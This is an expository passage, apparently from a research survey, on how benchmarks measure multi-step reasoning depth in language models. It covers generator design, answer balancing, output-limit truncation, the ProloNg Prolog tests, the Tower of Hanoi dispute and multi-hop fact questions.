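The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy, and in FLD×2 it explains part of the apparent effect of proof length. Longer proofs more often use a general rule, usually worded with "some" or "something", which models tend to treat as a claim about a single case. At a given proof length, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, scored 20 to 40 points lower on problems with such a rule. When Juran and colleagues changed only the quantifier, for example from "something" to "everything", the model's accuracy on these problems rose from 59 to 66 percent, a borderline result.

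The generator then adds distractors, statements that look relevant but don't affect the answer. Without them, every statement is part of the solution, so a deeper problem always has a longer prompt. A generator can keep the number of statements constant by giving shallow problems more distractors, but this also makes those problems harder, which can hide a real effect of depth. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 77 to 50 percent when they added 20 distractor rules, about 600 tokens of text. When they added 600 tokens of unimportant filler instead, its accuracy was 76 percent.

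Finally, the generator shuffles the statements. If the rules appeared in the order the solver needs them, a model could apply them from top to bottom without searching for the next one.

### Balancing and checking the answers

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on which answer is correct. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 77 percent of true statements right in *QMFOL*, 92 percent of statements that the premises neither prove nor disprove, and 12 percent of false ones. If a test had mostly true statements at shallow depths and mostly false ones at greater depths, scores would fall sharply as depth increased, even if depth itself had no effect. A test therefore needs the same mix of answers at every depth.

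Even when a benchmark has equal numbers of each answer, other features of a problem can give its answer away. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) shows that in randomly generated problems, a conclusion is more likely to be provable when there are more rules, so a model can do better than chance just by counting them. Removing this cue leaves countless others, such as the average length of a rule. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) instead makes problems with different answers look almost the same. Its generator first writes a problem whose conclusion does not follow, then makes a small edit so that the conclusion follows.

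Unprovable statements also need a depth, but they have no proof to measure. A researcher could instead measure how far a search gets, working backwards from the question or forwards from the facts, before it runs out of options. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* finds that balancing only the backward distance leaves the forward distance skewed, so the complexity of the rules still correlates with the answer.

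A solver, a separate program that works out what follows from the premises, then checks every problem. It catches distractors that accidentally prove the conclusion and other errors that would make the stored answer wrong. These errors are a particular concern in deeper problems, which have more statements that could be wrong. In *QMFOL*, a language model writes the English text and translates it back into logic, and a theorem prover confirms that the answer is unchanged. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of arguments that new information can overturn, also rejects candidates that fail its checks. A solver can't establish how hard a problem is for a model. *ArgGYM* describes its fifteen levels as increasingly rich in structure but doesn't claim that they are calibrated for difficulty.

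### Running the test

Generators use random numbers, which are determined by a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same problems, so every model can take an identical test and other researchers can repeat it. A new seed produces new problems, which rules out memorised answers. The form of the problems may still be familiar, because developers also train models on generated problems. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) released a generator of logic, planning and equation problems for this purpose. A new logic problem could be very familiar in form to a model trained on its output.

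Deep problems tend to need long reasoning traces, which can exceed the output limit. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong makes the limit look like a failure of reasoning, an issue that also arose in a dispute over Tower of Hanoi scores. Dropping them can inflate the score, because the remaining answers may come from the easier problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* lists Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 100 percent on its longest chains, but only three of the model's 20 attempts stayed within the limits. If the other 17 counted as failures, its score would be 15 percent. Reporting both figures shows how much the limit affects the score.

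Errors in reading a model's answer can be just as misleading. In *When Reasoning Collapses*, Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 scored 90 percent on *ProofWriter* problems of depth four when it answered directly and 0 percent when it was asked to reason. Two other models scored 0 percent on *ProofWriter* throughout. The paper concludes that reasoning collapses with depth, but guessing would get at least a third of these questions right, so a score of zero more likely means that the program failed to extract the answers or that the models gave them in the wrong form.

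### Chains of up to 128 steps

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, from November 2026, tests sixteen open models in three phases:

- The first is a plain chain of 1 to 128 rules, doubling each time.
- The second is a four-step chain with 1 to 128 distractor rules.
- The third is a five-step chain with distractors and one statement that contradicts the chain's second conclusion.

The model must answer True, False or Indeterminate. Each condition has 20 trials. The contradiction comes before the chain in one set of trials and after it in another.

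Chain length had little effect on accuracy. At 128 steps, eleven models got every valid trial right, three scored 95 percent, and the other two scored 85 and 70 percent. Contradictory premises lowered scores far more. On those trials, the seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long trace, scored 0 or almost 0, and the nine reasoning models scored between 8 and 73 percent.

| | 128-step chain | 128 distractors | Contradictory premises |
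|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 70 | 80 | 73 |
| A program that always answers True | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows the benchmark's main flaw. The correct answer is True in every trial of the first two phases, so a program that always answers True gets the same scores as Gemma. Some models did make mistakes when there were many distractors, so they were not all answering True automatically. But the perfect scores don't show that a model followed 128 steps. The instruction-tuned models were limited to 128 output tokens, far too few to write out 128 inferences.

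The third phase has a different flaw. Its correct answer is Indeterminate, but the prompt has no instruction to give that answer when premises conflict. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so True is also defensible. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend balanced answers and varied prompts. One remedy for the first phase would be to remove a link from a third of the chains, making the answer Indeterminate, and to have another third prove the opposite of the queried statement. A model would then have to check the chain to score well.

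The order of the rules may also have helped. The paper's worked example lists them in chain order, and its description of the first phase does not mention shuffling. With 20 trials, even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84 percent.

### Three kinds of step

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, from June 2026, has three tasks. In the grid task, the model tracks nine numbers in a square while the program rotates the square, shifts a row or swaps corners. In the pointer task, it tracks seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the social task, each step adds an alliance or rivalry among ten agents, and the model must update every relationship that follows from it. Five older models, none specialised for reasoning, attempted 40 problems per task at each of ten lengths from 5 to 50 steps, for 6,000 trials in all.

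The paper uses the p^N law to summarise each model's results on a task with a single per-step accuracy, p. It reports that the law explains over 90 percent of the variation in accuracy on the grid and pointer tasks. This can be checked against the paper's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which p is 0.929 on the grid task and 0.987 on the pointer task.

| Steps | Grid, predicted | Grid, measured | Pointers, predicted | Pointers, measured |
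|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 58 | 94 | 98 |
| 10 | 48 | 25 | 88 | 90 |
| 20 | 23 | 8 | 77 | 68 |
| 30 | 11 | 10 | 68 | 58 |
| 40 | 5 | 8 | 59 | 58 |
| 50 | 3 | 10 | 52 | 55 |

The pointer predictions explain about 85 percent of the variation across all ten lengths, and the grid predictions explain about 25 percent. At ten steps on the grid, the law is off by 23 points, well beyond the paper's margin of error of about 14. Claude's accuracy on the grid falls faster than predicted at first and then levels off at around 10 percent, which is the pattern a mix of easy and hard problems produces. The law also fails for DeepSeek on the pointers. It predicts 79 percent at five steps, where DeepSeek scored 38, and it can't account for the rise to 53 percent at 20 steps.

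These misfits affect the benchmark's main results. Claude's horizon length of 4.7 steps on the social task comes from the fitted law, which implies 48 percent accuracy at five steps. Claude scored 35 percent at that length, so its true horizon is probably shorter than any length the benchmark tested. The claim that frontier models keep meaningful accuracy at 50 steps on the other two tasks holds for Claude on the pointer task, but on the grid task Claude scored 10 percent and Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.

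### Correct answers reached through wrong steps

The generator computes the correct state after every step, so a program can compare each line of a model's trace with it and find the first mistake. Across the benchmark, 14.5 percent of correct final answers, or about 120 of 850, came after a wrong step. The share varies widely by task. For Claude, it was 8 percent on the pointer task and 56 percent on the social task, where Claude had only 25 correct answers in 400 attempts.

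The paper treats correct answers that follow a wrong step as lucky guesses. A manual check of 20 cases from the social task supports this reading, since it found no valid alternative route to the answer. But a model can also correct a mistake without writing down the correction, as in the experiments that planted errors in traces. A later operation can also make an earlier mistake irrelevant. In all these cases, the final answer is poor evidence that the model carried out every step. On the grid, 21 percent of Claude's correct answers, or about 15, followed a wrong step. If most of them came from long problems, they could account for much of the levelling off.

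### Backtracking, noise and lookahead

Problems with the same number of steps can differ in other ways that a generator can control. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) uses mazes described in sentences. The model has to list the moves to a goal, sometimes fetching a key to open a locked door. The generator sets the number of locked doors and the ratio of distracting to useful facts. It doesn't set the path length directly, so the researchers measure it afterwards and select mazes with the lengths they want.

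With two keys and no distracting facts, accuracy falls roughly exponentially with path length. The fitted curves reach 50 percent at about 59 moves for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at about one move for Llama-3.2-3B. On paths of 40 to 60 moves, Gemini's success rate drops from over 70 percent to about 20 percent as the ratio of distracting to useful facts rises from zero to one. More locked doors also lower accuracy, while shuffling the facts makes little difference on its own.

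The errors don't follow the simple law of a constant error rate per step, even though the curves look exponential. A mistake at step 5 is much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one, whereas a constant rate would make it equally likely in both. The team suggests that the complexity of the whole problem affects a model's reasoning from the start. Prompt length could also explain the difference, since a longer path takes more facts to describe.

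*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies how far a solver must search before it can choose its first step. For example, a room might have two doors, each leading to a corridor of 100 rooms, with the goal at the end of one corridor. Nothing near the start shows which door is right, so the solver has to explore about 100 rooms ahead. This distance is called the lookahead. A single corridor of 1,000 rooms has a lookahead of only one, because there is only one way to go.

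Their generator sets the lookahead between 2 and 800 and the number of branches at the start between 2 and 16. When models had to give the whole path, accuracy fell abruptly to around zero as the lookahead grew, and it fell at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than models not trained to reason. They rarely reached their output limits, and their traces became shorter on the hardest problems, so truncation doesn't explain the collapse. In 15 of 20 sampled problems where R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a connection from some intermediate point that was stated in the prompt.

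Problems with more branches also have much longer prompts, so the effects of branching and length cannot be fully separated here. With a lookahead of 100, a problem needs at least 201 points for two branches and 1,601 for sixteen. The test on single chains, which have no branches, is clearer. Models did better on these than on problems with two branches, but still failed when the chains became long. When the researchers listed the connections in path order, every model was nearly perfect.

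In a second version, the problems were written as sentences about a person with invented attributes, and models had to give only the next step. Accuracy at high lookaheads levelled off at chance, which was about one half with two branches and one quarter with four.

### Why the limit can be 5 steps or more than 128

In a plain chain, the solver needs to remember only the latest conclusion and find the one rule that applies to it. A step in the social task may change many relationships, and ten agents form 45 pairs. Claude's 35 percent at five steps corresponds to a per-step accuracy of 0.81. If each step required all 45 relationships to be right, with independent errors, the accuracy per relationship would be 99.5 percent. The same calculation for the seven variables in the pointer task gives 99.8 percent per variable. The social task's error rate is therefore about 15 times higher than the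 pointer task's per step, but only about 2.5 times higher per relationship or variable. This is only an illustration, because not every update involves every pair, but it suggests that much of the gap between the tasks comes from how much work counts as one step.

The answer format probably accounts for some of the rest. On the 128-step chains, a model needed only to write True. In the social task, it had to produce a trace in a strict format. Changing that format by adding a marker for each agent's position to the prompt raised Claude's score at 15 steps from 0 out of 20 to 4 out of 20. If the final answer was just whether two agents were allies or rivals, the near-zero scores are also suspicious, because guessing would be right about half the time.

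Comparing problems within one family avoids these differences. Juran and colleagues gave several models logic problems that were worded consistently and required every planned step.

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |

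Problems with more steps also had more premises, but this explains at most part of the decline. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy still fell from 58 percent on those with up to seven steps to 17 percent on those with 13 or more. This is good evidence that requiring more steps causes gpt-oss-120b to fail on this family of problems. The decline doesn't show a general depth limit for language models, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all of the same problems. On *QMFOL*, which has a different rule system and depths from 5 to 20, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent overall, with no clear decline at the greatest depth.

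## Experiments that separate depth from the length of prompt and answer

Deeper problems usually have longer prompts and answers, and the added length can lower accuracy by itself. A model may overlook a sentence in a long prompt or make a mistake while writing out a long answer. To separate the effects of length and depth, researchers have asked shallow and deep questions about the same text. They have also given models the whole plan for solving a problem, so that they only have to carry it out.

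### ProloNg: programs that grow with their proofs

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* introduced ProloNg in October 2026. ProloNg has 2,400 problems in Prolog, a programming language built from facts and rules. For example, the rule `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)` means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X and s holds for X. The model's task is to determine whether a program proves a query such as `p(o1,o2)`.

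The generator starts from the query and writes a rule for it, then a rule for each condition in that rule, until the longest branch reaches the chosen depth. Each property or relation has only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules. The generator also writes two nearly identical sets of facts about different objects. One set contains every fact the proof needs, and the other has a single fact changed so that the proof fails. Every program therefore has one provable and one unprovable query, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22.

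Every rule is needed for the proof, so the programs grow quickly with depth. The table gives medians, and its last column counts the separate statements a solver has to establish in a complete proof.

| Depth | Prompt length in tokens | Rules | Statements to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 197 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 690 | 23 | 57 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 95 | 229 |
| 16 | 17,059 | 666 | 1,557 |
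| 22 | 62,071 | 2,425 | 5,604 |

Accuracy fell sharply after depth 10 for most of the eight frontier reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped steeply between depths 14 and 16 and was near 50 percent at depth 22. GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy still fell to 67 percent at depth 20, or 34 percent after correcting for guesses. The corrected figure corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 0.947 if each of the 20 levels counts as a step, or 0.99975 if each of the roughly 4,255 statements in a proof at that depth counts as one.

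Most of the errors were provable queries judged unprovable. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not the query was provable, and GPT-5.5 did so to a lesser extent. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones. Its overall accuracy was close to chance, but random guessing would have accepted about half the queries of each kind. The drift toward "unprovable" is understandable, because a solver that overlooks a fact needed for the proof reaches the same verdict as one that correctly finds the fact missing.

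Even when the models correctly rejected a query, they often did so for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 84 unprovable queries at depth 22, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries named the fact the generator had altered. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share was 11 percent. GPT-5.5 itself did this classification, and the researchers checked a tenth of it by hand.

Some models may also have stopped working too soon. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per statement, too few to write out a full proof. The output limit of 64,000 tokens would have allowed about eleven per statement, roughly what the program uses, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher limit might raise the scores. The two Qwen3.5 models, however, often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

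### Shallow and deep queries about one program

To find out whether depth or prompt length caused the decline, the ProloNg team first used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer. They put length on a logarithmic scale and measured both factors in standard deviations. For the four open models they later retested, the coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth, and the depth effect was not statistically significant. With all eight models, the depth effect was significant but still small, at −0.18.

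This result suggests that length is the cause, but only weakly, because depth and length had a correlation of 0.97 in these data. A correlation that high makes the uncertainty in each coefficient about four times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated, since 1/√(1 − 0.97²) is 4.1. The length coefficient could also reflect the number of operations, because prompts from depth 10 onwards have 10 or 11 tokens for each statement in the proof.

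The team then generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about each one at six depths. A depth-4 query tests an intermediate conclusion of the depth-10 proof, so the prompt is as long for shallow queries as for deep ones. The correlation between depth and length fell to zero, and both effects were now clearly significant. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58 (coefficient −0.54), and the same increase in depth multiplied them by 0.70 (coefficient −0.36).

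| Depth | Tokens in original programs | Accuracy, original programs | Accuracy, shared programs of 2,604 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

In the shared programs, accuracy falls from 85.5 to 68.3 percent between depths 0 and 10, although the length stays the same. At depth 0, where the solver only has to look up a fact, lengthening the program lowers accuracy by about 14 points. Together, the two drops are slightly larger than the 29-point fall in the original test. This calculation lengthens the program first and then deepens the query. Nobody can check the reverse order, because no depth-10 program has 133 tokens.

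The coefficients also do not show that length matters more than depth in general. Lengths in the second test vary only because some depth-10 programs happened to be larger than others, and a wider range of lengths would have produced a larger coefficient. Two of the four models are the Qwen3.5 models that tended to run out of tokens, so some of the decline may come from unfinished answers.

Deeper queries in the shared programs still need more operations. In the original programs, a typical depth-2 query requires 7 statements and a depth-10 query 229. If the shared programs are similar, moving from depth 2 to depth 10 multiplies the depth by five and the operation count by more than thirty. The share of rules that matter to the query also rises, from about 3 percent to all of them. The experiment therefore shows that prompt length is not the whole explanation, but not whether the models struggle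 with long chains or with the total amount of work. Testing this would require queries with equal numbers of statements, some arranged in a long chain and others in a broad tree.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed a task in which the model never has to work out what to do next. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total.

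Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters first did this task by answering directly. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, so they could do a single step. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. With a constant per-step accuracy of 0.99, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

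The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still declined by this measure. But by a late turn, the conversation is longer and usually contains some of the model's own mistakes, and either the length or the mistakes could explain the decline.

To separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of the model's own earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. They replaced the model's earlier replies with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and then tested the model at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on their first turn, which the researchers attribute to the longer context. The totals also tend to grow over a hundred additions, so the arithmetic may be slightly harder by then. When the researchers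 put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the conversation was no longer. They call this effect self-conditioning. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Self-conditioning is an effect of earlier errors, so it does not affect runs that are still flawless, and Qwen3-32B's first mistakes must have another cause, such as the growing conversation. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model can recover from a mistake.

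Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the conversation. Another is that the software removes old reasoning traces from the conversation, so each turn starts without them. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not remove the effect of earlier errors, but deleting earlier turns from the prompt reduced it.

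Traces also let models do far more within a single turn. In another test, the user gave many words at once, and the researchers measured how many a model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without traces, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With them, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

These tasks are long but not deep. The lookups are independent, and a solver can add the numbers in pairs, so 2,176 words need only 13 rounds, one for the lookups and 12 for the additions. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task can in theory be done in parallel. Their results measure how many simple operations a model can complete without an error, which is closer to operation count than to reasoning depth.

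### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

A widely reported dispute in 2025 turned on the same distinction between knowing a method and carrying it out. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger one unit at a time. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three others:

- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a strip have to change sides.
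- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the solution wrong. As the puzzles grew, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell to nearly zero. Near that point their reasoning traces became shorter, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. The Apple researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

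The number of disks or checkers is a poor measure of how much work a puzzle takes. With N disks, the Tower of Hanoi needs 2^N − 1 moves, while Checker Jumping with N checkers on each side needs (N + 1)² − 1.

| N | Tower of Hanoi | Checker Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 168 |

Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so a decline that is gradual when plotted against moves can look abrupt when plotted against disks.

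The Tower of Hanoi has a high operation count and a very long answer, but little reasoning depth if it is graded by its shallowest solution. With ten disks, a solver who updates the pegs after every move takes 1,023 dependent steps. But a solver can also work out each move directly from its number. The place of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third place, so it moves disk 3. A similar rule gives the pegs, and a solver who knows both rules can work out move 700 without the 699 before it.

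### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the collapse came from the design of the test. Lawsen acknowledges that Claude Opus wrote most of the comment. Its first version assumed that models had to repeat their growing list of moves while they reasoned, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen recalculated with 10 tokens per move and estimated that twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000.

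The limit therefore cannot directly explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before reaching it. In the revised comment, Lawsen argues instead that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites outputs that break off with a remark about not making the answer too long.

In reply, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks and examined where the first mistake occurred. With ten disks, it typically came around move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is good evidence against early stopping as the main cause, because if a model had only stopped early, the moves it did list would be correct.

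Compounding errors would also produce early mistakes. At a constant error rate of 1 percent per move, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is. But in these results, the error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Even if "nearly perfect" meant only 95 percent, the same error rate would give 66 percent success with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and the paper reports a complete collapse there.

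The researchers also tested whether random sampling caused the failures, since a model normally picks each token partly by chance. They ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness, and it still failed at eight disks, where it succeeded in 18 percent of attempts with sampling. This is limited evidence, because a model without randomness gives essentially the same answer every time, and there is only one standard puzzle for each number of disks.

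Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was more damaging. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted failures on those cases against the models. The revised experiments stop at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say that the larger cases need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle's structure, and that their conclusion stands because most models already fail at three pairs.

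A three-pair solution has only 11 moves, so length is an unlikely reason for that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few River Crossing solutions in training, which would make the failure a problem of familiarity. Each move also needs more checking. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* points out that a solver can check a Blocks World move by looking at the top of a stack, but the safety rule in River Crossing involves everyone. The best small model trained for that study solved 81 percent of Blocks World puzzles larger than those it had trained on, while no model solved any River Crossing puzzle.

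Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The result suggests that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry out 32,767 moves. They could also have recalled the program, since it is a textbook example. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would defeat the purpose, because they wanted to measure how well models reason and execute steps themselves.

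The two sides agree more about the results than their papers' titles suggest. A model that has the algorithm and still makes mistakes has failed at execution, which is also how Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple experiments. The two sides disagree about whether to call that a failure of reasoning. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues still report a "complete accuracy collapse" and include an appendix that answers their critics.

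### Reruns with shorter answers and newer models

If long answers caused the Tower of Hanoi failures, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

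The same team restricted River Crossing to solvable cases. Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which requires about 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves succeed. Each case had only ten trials, but the difference is large, and Gemini did worse on the cases with shorter answers.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, kept the number of disks at ten and varied how many moves the model had to list. They supplied the binary rule for choosing disks and scrambled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still fell as Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had to list more moves. Since the number of disks was constant and the models did not need to find a method, this is stronger evidence than the original plots that answer length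 affects accuracy.

Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention, the process by which a model gathers information from earlier tokens, build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, one for the amount of noise and one for the number of ways to go wrong. When the second parameter equals 2, accuracy over c moves is

a(c) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

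where r is the noise parameter. If this curve passes 50 percent at 100 moves, it gives 94 percent at 50 moves and 16 percent at 200. A constant error rate would give 71 and 25 percent. The formula fits most of the eight tasks they tried, though a good fit does not prove that attention errors are the cause.

Splitting the puzzle into single moves can remove the effect of length almost completely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate model call handled each move, and the system repeated calls until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each call is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a four-vote lead lets through about one wrong move in 100 million, so the chance of a flawless run is 99 percent.

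Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such mistakes in Checker Jumping, where models were given the strategy and asked for each move in a separate call. Most moves had almost no errors, but once there were 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of identical letters when rewriting the board. With voting, its success rate fell from 76 percent with 11 pieces on each side to 16 percent with 12. When it could also plan eight moves ahead and combine overlapping predictions, it solved 76 percent of puzzles with 13. Different models had trouble with different moves, so these errors depended on the model and the notation as well as the puzzle.

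Results for newer models are mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. Models failed early on puzzles with many interacting constraints, such as Sudoku, and longer traces did not reliably help. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro found near-optimal plans for Blocks World problems, and its traces grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The shrinking traces seen in 2025 are therefore not a general property of reasoning models.

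### When answers are cut off

Output limits remain a problem with newer models because they can reason for so long. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, 35 percent of requests at the highest reasoning effort failed because of a limit on how long a single request could run. Requests were most likely to return nothing at this setting.

A cut-off reasoning trace can be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models with only part of their usual token allowance. With half the allowance, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17 percent when it reasoned and 53 percent when it answered without reasoning. Grok was much less affected and still scored 83 percent with a trace on a tenth of the allowance. A fixed limit can therefore change both the ranking of models and the apparent benefit of reasoning.

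Leaving out unfinished answers can inflate scores, as with Phi-4-reasoning-plus and gpt-oss-20b in the results from Islam and colleagues. The perfect score of gpt-oss-20b on their 128-step chains omits two of its 20 attempts. Counting those two as failures would lower the score to 90 percent.

When a length limit cuts off some answers, researchers can report accuracy as a range instead of counting those answers as wrong or dropping them. If a model answers a share c of all problems correctly and the limit cuts off a share t, its accuracy without the limit would lie between c and c + t, provided its finished answers stayed the same. Suppose a model gets 80 percent right at depth 4 with 5 percent cut off, and 40 percent right at depth 16 with 45 percent cut off. The ranges are 80 to 85 percent and 40 to 85 percent, so accuracy without the limit could fall steeply between the two depths or not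 fall.

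## Chains of real-world facts: separating depth from familiarity

The problems about zorps and blicks put every fact in the prompt. Questions about the real world usually don't, so a model can also fail because it never learned one of the facts. Suppose a model knows any given fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then knows both facts in 81 percent of two-hop questions and all four facts in 66 percent (0.9^4) of four-hop questions. Accuracy would fall with depth even if the model made no mistakes in combining the facts it knew. This decline follows the same formula as the compounding law, so the shape of the curve can't be used to distinguish missing knowledge from mistakes in reasoning.

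Real facts are not independent, and the facts in a chain can become more familiar as it grows. A chain that starts with an obscure short film may lead to its director, then to the director's country, then to that country's capital. Each step reaches something that more people have written about, so the later facts are easier to recall than the first. But the combination of facts becomes rarer. Many texts name a film with its director, but few mention the film and the capital of the director's country.

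### Building questions from linked facts

Wikidata is a public database that stores facts as triples, such as (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment). Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, joined such triples to build 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions. For example, a second triple gives Bernd Eichinger as the founder of Summit Entertainment, so a template can produce the question "Who founded the company that distributed La La Land?" The company is the bridge entity, the middle answer that links the two facts. They kept such a question only if the film's Wikipedia summary mentioned the company but not the founder, and the company's summary mentioned the founder. They then added distractor paragraphs to the relevant ones, for a total of ten.

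Other questions in the dataset don't state the second hop explicitly. A rule that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather turns two triples into "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" These questions average 8 words. Questions that require finding two bridge entities and comparing them, such as which of two films has the older director, average 17. Adding steps therefore tends to change the length and type of the question. The grandfather question needs two hops only if the solver hasn't read a sentence naming Lincoln's maternal grandfather.

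Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in existing datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to one appeared in the other, and crowd workers rewrote the result as a single question. The dataset has six arrangements of two to four hops, some with parallel branches. One question asks when the restaurant chain that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean is located. Like the question about the two films, it takes three steps but has a depth of two.

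### Shortcuts in the supplied paragraphs

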